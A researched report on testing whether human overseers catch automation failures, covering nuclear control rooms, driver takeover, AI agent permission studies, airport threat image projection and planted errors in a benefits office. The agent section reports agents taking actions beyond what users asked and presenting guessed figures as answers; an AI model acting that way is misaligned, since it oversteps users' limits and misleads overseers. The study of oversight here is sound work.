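Automatic systems do much of the work in a nuclear plant, while operators watch and intervene. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews how well companies have designed their control rooms for the people in them. Its guide to these reviews, NUREG-0711, has twelve elements, including staffing, training, procedures and display design. The test most relevant here is integrated system validation, part of the verification and validation element, which tries out the whole control room with the crew, equipment and procedures working together. An NRC document on simulators describes it as the key activity for establishing the design of the operating consoles.

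The company first chooses scenarios that cover normal operation, equipment failures and accidents. Some include failures of the displays and controls themselves. Trained crews then work through the scenarios in a simulator that closely matches the real control room's panel layout and the plant's responses. The crews should have the same range of experience as the plant's staff and the same mix of supervisors and operators as a real shift. People who helped design the control room should not take part, because they know too much about it.

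The company also sets the acceptance criteria before the trial. For example, the crew might have to start a backup pump within ten minutes, or keep a temperature within a certain limit. Other measures, such as workload ratings and situation-awareness probes, mainly help explain the result. If a crew fails a criterion, the company has to find and correct the cause, and may have to repeat the test. A hospital could do the same for its automatic queue. It might require the clinician to find every patient with a missed large bleed within ten minutes, then run the trial at night with the usual interruptions.

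Much of this method comes from O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues (1997), in *Integrated System Validation*, a report prepared for the NRC. They treat validation as an inference from a small trial to a working plant, so the simulator, scenarios, crews and measures must all represent real operation. Trials usually involve few crews. If six crews all deal with a fault in time, the true rate at which crews fail to do so could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence. The conclusion that the control room works therefore depends heavily on how demanding the scenarios were and whether the different measures agree.

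NuScale Power, an American reactor company, used simulator trials of this kind to find out how many people it needed to run up to twelve small reactors from one control room. It first validated a crew of six licensed operators, then tested a crew of three. In the simulator, the three-person crews met the criteria for completing their tasks, with acceptable workload and situation awareness, and the NRC approved the staffing plan in 2021.

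However, these reactors can shut down and cool themselves without operator action in the accidents they are designed to withstand. The trial is good evidence that the crew can manage a plant where they need to do very little in an emergency. A hospital that needs a clinician to catch every missed bleed in its queue could not expect the same result from a similar ratio of people to machines.

### How attention fades

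A person who watches a reliable system alone has a harder job than a control-room crew, which has procedures to follow and colleagues to talk to. Norman Mackworth studied this problem in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Observers watched a pointer move round a dial in small steps and reported the occasional jumps of twice the usual distance. They missed about 16% of these double jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

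Something similar happens in automated cars. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton asked participants to watch for hazards while a simulated car drove itself for 40 minutes. Participants detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly as the drive went on. They also found the task demanding and stressful, so having too little to do probably didn't cause the decline.

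People monitor a system less well when they have other work, especially if the system always seems equally reliable. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people carry out several flight tasks by hand while an automated system watched the engines. People caught about 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it varied. Those whose only task was to monitor the system did well even when its reliability was constant. This suggests that clinicians who watch the queue while treating patients need a separate test from those who only watch the queue.

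These findings make testing difficult because the hardest failure to catch is the first one after a long run of good performance. Once participants have seen a failure, they expect another, so each person provides roughly one useful observation of how people respond to an unexpected failure. Testers need 59 errors to support a claim that the miss rate is under 5%, so they would need 59 people, each of whom catches the failure after a long, uneventful session. A shorter test with many failures costs much less, but it measures how people perform when they already expect failures.

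### Touching the controls and driving safely

Researchers have measured in detail how long drivers take to resume control when a self-driving car reaches its limits and calls on them. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton had 26 people travel along a simulated motorway and take back control when the car asked them to, in situations that were not urgent. Drivers took a median of about 4.6 seconds when they had nothing else to do and about 6.1 seconds when reading a magazine. The slowest response took almost 26 seconds. If a designer allowed only the median time, half the drivers would not have enough.

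*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, pooled 129 studies. Drivers took longer to take over when they were holding a device or doing another task that needed their eyes. They were faster in urgent situations, when the warning was a sound or vibration, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. The effect of earlier takeovers is another reason to be careful with averages over repeated trials.

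Drivers do not regain full control of a car as soon as they take the wheel. In *Transition to Manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014), drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise the car's position in its lane after the automation switched off. *"Take Over!"* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Drivers with less time decided sooner but generally took over less well, so a trial that recorded only the first touch of the controls would have made the shorter warning look better.

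For the CT queue, testers should likewise record separately when the clinician opens the missed patient's scan, when they recognise the bleed, and when the patient reaches treatment. If the clinician opens the scan in ten seconds but needs fifteen minutes to work out why the patient is so far down the queue, a faster alert will do little to shorten the delay.

In most takeover studies, the car alerts the driver to take over. These trials measure how people respond to an alarm, which is a different skill from noticing a failure that the system has missed. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested this harder case on a real track in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). Participants were told to supervise a car with very reliable steering and speed control as they drove. After about half an hour, the car failed to avoid an object in its path. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object even though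 they were looking at it.

The researchers had explained the system's limits, and reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but some drivers still seem to have expected the car to deal with the object. Gaze sensors would have recorded these drivers as attentive. The fact that someone is watching a system, whatever kind it is, is therefore only weak evidence that they are ready to act.

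### How many vehicles one person can supervise

If a vehicle rarely needs help, its owner will want one person to look after several. Robotics researchers often estimate the maximum number with a simple formula:

number of vehicles = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can safely run without attention, and interaction time is how long the person needs to help it. Suppose each vehicle can run for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of help. The person could help five others while the first ran by itself, so the formula gives six vehicles per person.

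But a person who turns to a new vehicle must first find out where it is and what its task was. If this takes another minute, during which the vehicle waits, the same calculation gives only about four vehicles. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Cummings and Mitchell added several kinds of waiting to a model of drone supervision, and the predicted number of drones fell by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of what was happening and did not realise that a drone needed attention. Even when the drones were highly automated and the operator dealt only with exceptions, this reduced the predicted capacity by 36%.

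The formula also assumes that no two vehicles need help at once. If six vehicles each need help a sixth of the time, at random, there is about a 60% chance that at least one of the others already needs help when a vehicle calls. A real company would therefore plan for fewer vehicles per person, or have several people share a larger fleet so that someone is usually free. Neither arrangement helps much if one fault, such as a lost network connection, stops the whole fleet at once, so a trial should include such a fault.

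Companies already operate with fairly high ratios. CNBC reported in *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023) that Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since stopped its service, had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. The cars received help 2% to 4% of the time, so an assistant would have been busy for 30% to 80% of a shift. But the assistants mostly answered requests from the cars. One person can do this for 20 cars much more easily than they can watch 20 cars for mistakes that the cars have not noticed, so a ratio that works for answering requests is weak evidence that it would work for catching mistakes.

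### Overseeing a software agent

A software agent is an AI system that carries out many steps on a computer after a single instruction. It might write and test a program, book a trip or fill in forms on a website. Most agents in user studies do not fall under the AI Act's high-risk rules, but a public body could use the same technology to process benefit applications, and the person overseeing it would face similar problems.

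*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes four kinds of oversight work among software developers: setting limits for the agent in advance, planning the task with it, watching it work, and reviewing the result afterwards. The review can happen at any convenient time. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), for example, university tutors read an AI assistant's old conversations. But while an agent is running, the person may have only seconds before it takes the next step.

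Planning with the agent seems to prevent problems better than it helps people deal with them. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people use four oversight strategies with agents on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the strategies built around a plan, but these strategies did not improve people's success at stopping such actions, once visible, to the same extent. Although the reduction in harm is still useful, a provider that reported only how often things went wrong might credit the overseer with an improvement that came mostly from changes in the agent's behavior.

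Approving each step gives people more chances to intervene. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured how well people used those chances. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or denied every action. In another group, a second AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The remaining participants wrote four standing rules beforehand, covering spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule said whether the agent could always do this, had to ask first, or could never do it.

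| Arrangement | Unrequested actions blocked | Permission requests per person | Total time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| AI model refers some actions | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The standing rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because people avoided making firm ones. They chose "ask first" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved about two thirds of the unrequested actions referred to them. People who had to decide on every action allowed only about 40% of the same actions. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but Yan recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment. Participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control.

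The people who had to approve or deny every action also denied about 6% of the actions that the task required. Calculated from the group averages, d′ was about 1.8 and the criterion c was about 0.7, so they could tell the two kinds of action apart fairly well but leaned towards approval. Some of the "misses" were arguably not mistakes, because what counts as an error here depends partly on what the user wants. For example, 88% of the group allowed the agent to phone the airport to confirm a flight, which was not part of the task but which many travellers would welcome. Only 21% let it announce publicly that they were away.

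Asking people to confirm an agent's work at sensible points during a task may be a good compromise between having them approve everything and having them check only at the end. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 48 people finished tasks 13.54% faster when they confirmed the work at intermediate steps, and 81% preferred this. Intermediate checks save time because people can correct an early mistake before the agent builds on it, but the experiment does not show that people missed fewer mistakes.

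People can also watch the agent live and interrupt it. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) covers websites with manipulative designs, such as preselected extras. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for these designs when they supervised an agent, often because they ended the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. This is safe but leaves the task unfinished. Eight participants said they kept switching between the agent's written plan and the browser, and often missed actions because the screen changed quickly. A slower agent might be easier to supervise but less attractive to buyers.

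### Reviewing what the agent did

Someone who returns to a finished task has to judge it from the result and a record of the steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how best to present that record, using Magentic-UI, an agent from Microsoft Research. In the first study, 12 employees of a technology company asked the agent, among other things, how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it could not find the real one, and only three of the six participants noticed.

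The researchers then tried three kinds of summary with another 12-person group. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a text supported each claim with links, and a checklist showed which requirements the agent had met and what it had assumed.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of steps | 39% | 92% |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% |
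| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

Participants used each design on different tasks, so the differences between designs may partly reflect task difficulty. But participants' explanations support the ranking. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes it easy to see that the agent visited the right website, but not that it copied the wrong price. The list of assumptions draws attention to guesses that people might not otherwise question.

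When the researchers combined these lessons in a new interface, participants found errors faster than with the original one. Their overall accuracy did not improve meaningfully, though with only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest gain. Participants were more confident in the agent when they missed an error, which could make the new interface worse for high-risk work despite the time it saves.

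Programmers who checked an agent's code had a similar problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills used a coding agent for six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious fault that made an automatic check fail in two, and had a silent fault that passed the check in the other two. The researchers had told everyone that the check covered only basic functions.

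Participants fixed the silent fault in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the silent faults and beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so an employer who assigned oversight to the most enthusiastic user of agents might choose the wrong person.

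Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time may have gone to the repair. They also spent a larger share of the successful tasks not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish success from failure. Likewise, drivers on the test track looked straight at the object they hit. These results suggest that a company cannot monitor the quality of oversight by counting clicks or tracking eyes.

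Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 50% of silent faults when the task came directly after one with an obvious fault, but only one of eleven (9%) when a correct task came in between. The difference was statistically significant, but the lower figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. People also did better in the second half of the experiment (51%) than in the first (28%). By then they had seen how their earlier solutions performed and had more practice, and either or both could explain the improvement.

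### What approval rates show

Developers of agents can see how often users approve permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 93% of them. A later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives 97%. These rates don't show whether users read the requests before approving them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

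However, a high approval rate does not by itself show inattention. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect overseer will approve 97% of them. In Yan's study, people who had to approve or refuse each action allowed 94% of the required actions and 40% of the unrequested ones. If only 1% of the actions had been unrequested, people approving at the same rates would have allowed about 93% of all actions while still stopping most of the unrequested ones. As with override counts, a company can interpret the approval rate only if it knows which requests users should have refused.

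Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, according to Anthropic, so they do not approve everything automatically. But people can form an opinion about a plan more easily than about a routine command, and they may reject a plan because they want a different approach rather than because it is dangerous.

Anthropic also ran a more direct test of whether people step in. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code in a test environment, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Each tester saw one such command, so the results are independent, and the sample is large enough to put the true refusal rate under these conditions between about 12% and 16%. Anthropic's automatic check, an AI model that reviews each action, blocked 89% of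 the same commands.

This is strong evidence that many people in that position were not checking properly. It probably overstates the problem in ordinary work, since the testers had no project of their own to protect and may have thought nothing in a test environment could cause real damage. Anthropic published the results to support its decision to make the automatic check the default for most of its individual and team customers, so independent replication would be valuable. The post also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so it is unclear how well they could tell harmful commands from harmless ones.

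Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like a decline in vigilance, but the testers who reached 50 requests may have been less careful from the start, since people who approve everything quickly get through more requests. Randomly assigning when the dangerous command appears, and following up everyone who was due to see it, would separate the two explanations.

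Anthropic found a pattern in real use similar to that in its trial. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users choose which mode to work in, however, and those who approve commands by hand may do riskier work. In an earlier evaluation, the automatic check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and Anthropic advised against using it as a substitute for careful human review of critical systems.

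### What carries over to other systems

The method of the control-room trials suits other fields well because it does not depend on nuclear technology. A hospital, a bank or a maker of software agents can choose the failures in advance, define what counts as handling them in time, and test trained people on the finished system. It can place a failure late in a long session and include failures that set off no alarm. A full simulator, however, may cost more than a small provider can afford.

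The time people have to step in differs between systems, so results from one setting do not carry over to another. Gaube and colleagues apply the same idea of oversight to fast-moving situations, such as automated driving, and to slower decisions, such as medical ones. A driver may have five seconds, while someone reviewing code can usually take another five minutes, and the programmers who found the silent faults generally took longer. Slowing people down might therefore improve the review of an agent's work, but it would be useless on a motorway. For each system, the provider has to estimate how long a failure takes to cause harm and compare this with the slower overseers' times, not the average.

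The consequences of stopping the system also matter. NuScale's reactors can cool themselves, and pausing a coding agent does little harm. But a car that stops in the fast lane creates a new danger, and stopping an agent does not recall an email it has already sent. A provider that relies on results from another industry should check that its own system is as easy to stop and its mistakes are as easy to undo.

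Good results from control rooms are particularly risky to apply elsewhere because the operators are so different from other overseers. Nuclear operators hold licences, practise emergencies in simulators and work in crews. An official who watches an agent process benefit applications may be alone, with a day's training and other duties. A developer can also change the agent's behaviour overnight, leaving the official to oversee a system that nobody has tested with people, while a control room may keep the same displays for years.

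## Planted errors in live work

Laboratory experiments and simulator trials show what overseers do when they know they are being tested. In ordinary work the system's errors are rare, and nobody may ever discover the ones that overseers miss. If the CT tool misses a small bleed and the clinician agrees with it, the hospital's log records only that they agreed. The hospital can't calculate a hit rate from this because it doesn't know how many errors occurred.

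One way round this is to mix planted errors into the real work, so that the organisation knows how many there were. Airports have done this with baggage screeners for many years.

### How airports test baggage screeners

Many airports use threat image projection (TIP), a system that inserts a picture of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The idea is older than airport screening. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces its principles to Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

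*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes how threat image projection works. The system picks a fictional item from a library and places it at random in the images of about 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again without it, because the bag could also contain a real weapon. If it was not, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. When a screener overlooks a fictional item, the system records a miss and displays a message.

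European countries can include TIP in their national aviation security plans, alongside measures such as searching a set percentage of bags by hand. According to Buser and colleagues, the EU requires extra training for screeners whose TIP scores fall below a threshold. These screeners often have to pass a certification test again before returning to the X-ray machine. Some airports also reward or penalise staff based on their scores, so it matters whether the scores reliably measure individual performance.

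### How much a score reveals about one person

Fictional items differ in difficulty, so a screener may get a low score through bad luck. Reliability measures how far this happens. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people, and it runs from 0 (all luck) to 1 (no luck). If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long should have a reliability of:

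kr ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r]

Buser and colleagues checked this formula against about 1.2 million responses from 728 screeners at a European airport between 2015 and 2019, and it fitted well. In the first six months, 93 fictional items per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. Doubling the number of items should raise the reliability to 1.4 ÷ 1.7, or about 0.82.

| Reliability | Items needed, first six months | Items needed, last six months | Good enough for |
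|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | A first indication, or comparing groups |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | Decisions about a person, such as retraining |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | The same decisions, with more confidence |

In the last six months, about 82% of the screeners saw too few items to reach 0.8, and none saw enough to reach 0.9. An airport that sent people for retraining based on those six months would have picked some of them largely by chance.

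The test needed more items because it had become too easy. As the average hit rate rose towards the maximum, good and very good screeners got almost the same score. The data don't show how much of the rise came from better skills and how much from screeners recognising the items. Recognition is plausible because each type of machine drew on a library of only about 1,000 images, and the airport had to replace only a tenth of them a year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest items when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

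A reliable score could still measure the wrong thing, such as skill at spotting fake images. To check this, the researchers compared TIP scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of these items on average. The researchers estimated that if one screener finds 79%, another whose TIP hit rate is one standard deviation higher finds about 85%. TIP scores therefore reflect real detection, but only moderately. They also overstate how well screeners detect real items, because screeners did better on the fictional ones.

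The system recorded hits and misses but no usable false alarms, because screeners reject many bags for ordinary reasons such as a large bottle of liquid. Without a false alarm rate, nobody can calculate d′ for the screeners.

### Whether planted items improve detection

TIP is also meant to make screeners better at the job. Fictional weapons make targets less rare, which should counter the low-prevalence effect. The immediate feedback may also help motivate screeners.

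The evidence for this benefit is weaker than the evidence for TIP as a measure. Hit rates at the European airport rose over four years, but every screener there worked with TIP, so there was no comparison group, and familiarity with the images could explain the rise. A better study would switch TIP off on some randomly chosen lanes and send covert testers through every lane. Buser and colleagues also mention that screeners who only ever see fictional threats may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no fictional item.

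Pooled results can be useful even without individual scores. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on security screening, describes a study of TIP data from airport checkpoints in which detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. An airport could respond to such a result by shortening screeners' turns at the machine.

### Forced errors and mystery shopping

Two public bodies have proposed something similar for AI systems. In its guide to the AI Act, Spain's AI supervision agency (AESIA) recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system makes deliberate mistakes. The provider would build the mode, and the deployer would use it to test the system before release and to train staff.

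In the guide's benefits example, the system proposes a range of aid that does not fit the family's income and needs. The official has to notice this, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct range. In its medical example, a doctor has to do the same with an unsuitable dose of insulin. Requiring a correction as well as a rejection is sensible, because someone who only senses that an amount is off may replace it with another wrong one.

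However, the guide restricts the mode to test environments, because a deliberate error in live work could lead to a real one. This protects the families but gives up what makes TIP valuable. Officials using a test system expect mistakes, and may still miss the same ones on an ordinary afternoon with forty files to get through.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, comes closer to testing live work. Its advice page for organisations that use AI, *Human review*, suggests "mystery shopping exercises" in which "deliberately misleading information is provided if the human disagrees with the AI". Taken literally, this means the organisation would mislead reviewers only after they had disagreed with the AI. The ICO presumably means that the organisation supplies misleading information to see whether reviewers will disagree.

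The ICO's page lists mystery shopping only among the "options to consider". The ways to meet the ICO's expectations include keeping a log of overrides and giving reviewers a manageable caseload, so an organisation could follow the main advice without planting any errors. The page also leaves out how many misleading cases to use and how to keep them from affecting anyone.

ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a newer draft chapter on automated decisions, requires reviewers to have real influence over every decision before it takes effect, but does not mention mystery shopping. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the consultation on the draft closed in May 2026, and a statutory code is unlikely to take effect before 2027.

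Planted errors could still help an organisation comply. The ICO's *Guidance on AI and data protection* (2023) warns that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, the decisions may legally count as solely automated. A high hit rate on planted errors would be good evidence that reviewers are paying attention.

Neither the Spanish guide nor the ICO's page names an organisation that has run such a test, and no deployer seems to have published results from planting errors in its own live work with an AI system. The closest example is probably Anthropic's trial with dangerous commands, but Anthropic is a provider, not a deployer, and it ran the trial with paid testers in a test environment. How well the method would work in an office is therefore partly guesswork.

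### A test for a benefits office

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system that reads each application for family aid and proposes a monthly payment. Twenty caseworkers each decide about 40 cases a day, and no letter or money goes out until one of them approves or changes the proposal. In a quarter with 60 working days, they decide about 48,000 cases. The system is wrong on about 2% of them.

The planted errors should resemble the ones that the system really makes, which the office can collect from past appeals and audits. They might include these:

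| Type of error | Example | Where the caseworker could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Misread document | The system treats a weekly wage as a monthly one | The payslip |
| Missing fact | The proposal leaves out the family's third child | The application form |
| Wrong rule | The system applies last year's income limit | The current rules |
| Confused identity | The proposal counts a namesake's savings | The bank statement |

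About half the errors should make the payment too high and half too low, because a caseworker may watch for only one kind. Some should leave a family with no payment and others should reduce it by only a few euros, so that the office can weight the results by severity. The office should leave out biases that show only across hundreds of cases, since no caseworker could find them in a single file.

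If 1% of the workload consists of planted errors, each caseworker gets 24 in a quarter and the office gets 480. Suppose the caseworkers catch 70%. If the correlation between one person's results (ρ) is 0.1, the margin of error for the whole office is about ±7 percentage points. For one caseworker who catches 17 of 24, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 85%, so that person could be a good overseer or a poor one. With a similar catch rate over a full year and 96 planted errors, the interval would still run from about 61% to 79%.

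The office should also plant an equal number of fictional cases in which the proposal is correct. This takes up another 1% of the workload but lets the office measure false alarms, which the airport could not do. If the caseworkers change 5% of these correct proposals, they are probably also changing more than 2,300 correct proposals among the real cases, while catching about 670 wrong ones. And because some of the planted proposals are correct, a caseworker who recognises a fictional family still has to check whether anything is wrong.

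A computer should insert the planted errors at irregular intervals, because caseworkers would soon learn when they could relax if one arrived exactly every hundred files. The planted errors raise the share of wrong proposals from 2% to nearly 3%, so the measured hit rate may be slightly higher than it would be without them.

#### Keeping planted cases away from real people

Planting errors in fictional families' applications is safer than changing only the AI's proposal in a real one. Everything else in a real file would be authentic, but if the caseworker missed the error and the safeguards failed, a real family would receive the wrong amount. The ICO also points out that data protection rules do not apply to synthetic data that nobody can link to a living person, though an office usually needs some real data to make the invented cases realistic, and must check that no real family is recognisable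 in them.

Each fictional case would carry a marker hidden from the caseworker. When the caseworker decides the case, the software would send the decision to a test log instead of the payment system. As a second barrier, the fictional family would have a bank account number that the payment system always rejects. Every evening, someone outside the team would check that as many planted cases left the queue as entered it. The office would also have to keep these cases out of its official statistics and out of any data for retraining the AI, which could otherwise learn from the planted mistakes.

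A careful caseworker may phone the family or look up a tax record and quickly discover that neither exists. To prevent this, the office could add matching entries to the records caseworkers consult and have the test team answer the phone. If a caseworker asks the family about the fact the system got wrong, that should count as noticing the error, even if the caseworker has not yet changed the amount.

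#### Feedback and scores

The caseworkers should know from the start that the programme exists, roughly how many cases it involves and what the office will do with the results. As soon as they submit a decision on a fictional case, the software should tell them that it was fictional, what was wrong and which document would have shown it. Waiting until the end of the week would make it harder for colleagues to warn each other, but by then few people would remember the file. The software should show no message on real cases, because a message that a case contains no planted error could easily sound like confirmation that the AI was right.

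Each caseworker would see their own score, and so would one trainer who is not their manager. Managers would see results for the whole office, broken down by type of error and time of day. If nearly everyone misses the outdated income limit, the office should ask the provider to show the rule's date on the screen, which will probably help more than retraining twenty people.

### Objections to planting errors

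The most obvious worry is that fake errors are easier to spot than real ones, and at airports this is partly true. In Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger's *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), screeners found visible flaws in 24% of a sample of TIP images and unrealistic scenarios in 26%, and 34% had at least one of these problems. The researchers argue that TIP still serves its purpose because the other two thirds looked realistic.

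Planted errors are easier to disguise in a benefits office, since a wrong amount on a screen looks the same whether the system or a tester produced it. The invented family is more likely to reveal the test, perhaps because its documents are suspiciously complete. The office can check by giving experienced staff a mix of real and fictional files and asking them to pick out the fictional ones. If they do better than chance, the hit rate probably overstates how often staff catch real errors, though it may still be useful for comparing interfaces.

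Staff also learn the patterns, as the screeners may have done. It helps to add new cases and retire those that almost everybody catches. But if the office keeps making the test harder, a falling hit rate no longer tells it whether its caseworkers have got worse. It could keep a small set of cases that it uses rarely and never discusses, and compare results on those from year to year.

The Spanish guide's objection, that planted errors can hurt people, is harder to answer for some systems than for others. In the benefits office, fictional families and a blocked payment route remove most of the danger. A hospital could add a fictional patient to the CT queue, but the clinician would spend minutes on that scan while real patients waited. The hospital could suspend the programme on busy nights, but it would then learn nothing about the hours when clinicians are most likely to miss a bleed. Where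 an error takes effect within seconds, as in a moving vehicle, the guide is surely right, and the test should be run in a simulator.

Finally, caseworkers may reasonably see the programme as surveillance, because their employer is deliberately deceiving them and recording how they respond. Telling them about it in advance and involving their representatives in the design makes it less deceptive, and limiting who sees the scores makes it less threatening. The ICO wants reviewers to be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. There is also a practical reason for restraint, since a caseworker whose job depends on catching planted errors will start rejecting proposals just in case.

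But promising that scores will never have consequences goes too far, because a caseworker who misses nearly every error would still be deciding whether families can pay their rent. A fair compromise would be to allow retraining, but not punishment, once a caseworker has seen enough planted errors for a reliable score. At the airport, a reliability of 0.8 took an average of 214 items. If the same were true here, a caseworker who sees 96 planted errors a year would need more than two years to reach it. An office that wants to act sooner should have a colleague review some of the caseworker's real decisions before drawing any conclusion.

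## Records and observation of oversight in real use

Few organisations plant errors in their own work, but most keep some record of what their overseers decide. Such records can cover thousands of real cases, handled under ordinary time pressure by people who were not thinking about a test. But nobody knew in advance which outputs were wrong, so the organisation has to work this out afterwards.

### What an override rate leaves out

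The override rate, the share of the system's outputs that overseers changed or rejected, is the easiest figure to take from a log, but it doesn't show whether those overrides were correct. Suppose the CT tool is wrong on 50 scans in every 1,000, and two hospitals that use it both have an override rate of 5%. Clinicians at the first hospital override only the wrong outputs, and they catch all of them. Clinicians at the second barely look at the scans and reject one output in twenty at random, so per 1,000 scans they catch two or three errors and reject about 47 correct outputs.

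Changes in the rate are hard to interpret too. If it falls from 5% to 2% after an update, the tool may have improved, the clinicians may have stopped checking, or the new screen may have made it harder to disagree. Approval rates for software agents are ambiguous for the same reason.

To tell these possibilities apart, a hospital needs to record several things about each case:

| What to record | What it helps to establish | How it can mislead |
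|---|---|---|
| The output as displayed, and the software version | What the clinician actually saw | A score recalculated later may differ from the one on the screen |
| Time from display to decision | Whether the clinician had time to open the scan at all | A long gap may only be an interruption |
| The decision | How often clinicians disagree, and in which direction | Agreement may come from checking or from habit |
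| The reason | Whether the clinician knew something the tool did not | People may pick the first option in a menu |
| The later outcome | Who was right | It is often missing for one of the two choices |

If an organisation asks overseers for a reason only when they disagree with the system, it discourages disagreement and collects no reasons for the far more numerous cases in which they agree. A hospital could instead ask clinicians for a one-line reason in a random 2% of cases, whatever they decided.

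Outcomes are the hardest part to record and interpret. If a clinician sends a patient home with a missed bleed and another hospital treats it, the first hospital may never find out. The decision can also change the outcome. When police protect a woman because of a high risk score and nobody attacks her, the score may have been too high, or the protection may have worked.

One remedy is to have a second expert judge a random sample of cases without seeing the system's output or the first person's decision. The hospital can then estimate both the hit rate and the false alarm rate. But this is expensive, because a sample of 1,000 scans would contain only about 50 errors.

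Records also have to be kept until outcomes are known. Article 26(6) of the AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months. That is probably long enough to discover most missed bleeds, but outcomes in policing or child welfare can take years to emerge.

### Override rates in four public bodies

Public bodies have used risk scores long enough that some override rates are available. The four below come from different kinds of sources and are not directly comparable.

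| Tool | What staff could change | How often they did | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| VioGén, Spain | Police officers could raise a risk level but not lower it | About 5% of cases (2014 source) | In use, with a new protocol since 2025 |
| RisCanvi, Catalonia | Prison staff could change a risk level | About 3% of cases (reported in 2021) | In use |
| Profiling of the unemployed, Poland | Job centre staff could change a person's profile | 0.58% of cases (soon after the 2014 launch) | Ended in 2019 |
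| Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Pennsylvania | Call workers could reject a "mandatory" investigation if a supervisor agreed | 34% of such cases (August 2016 to December 2017) | The county describes it as in use, in a later version |

VioGén helps Spanish police decide how much protection to give a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner. In the version that Eticas Foundation's *Auditoría Externa del sistema VioGén* (2022) examined, an officer marked 35 risk indicators as present or absent, and the system added up their weights to produce one of five risk levels, from "not appreciated" to "extreme". Officers kept the automatic level in 95% of cases, according to a 2014 work cited in the audit.

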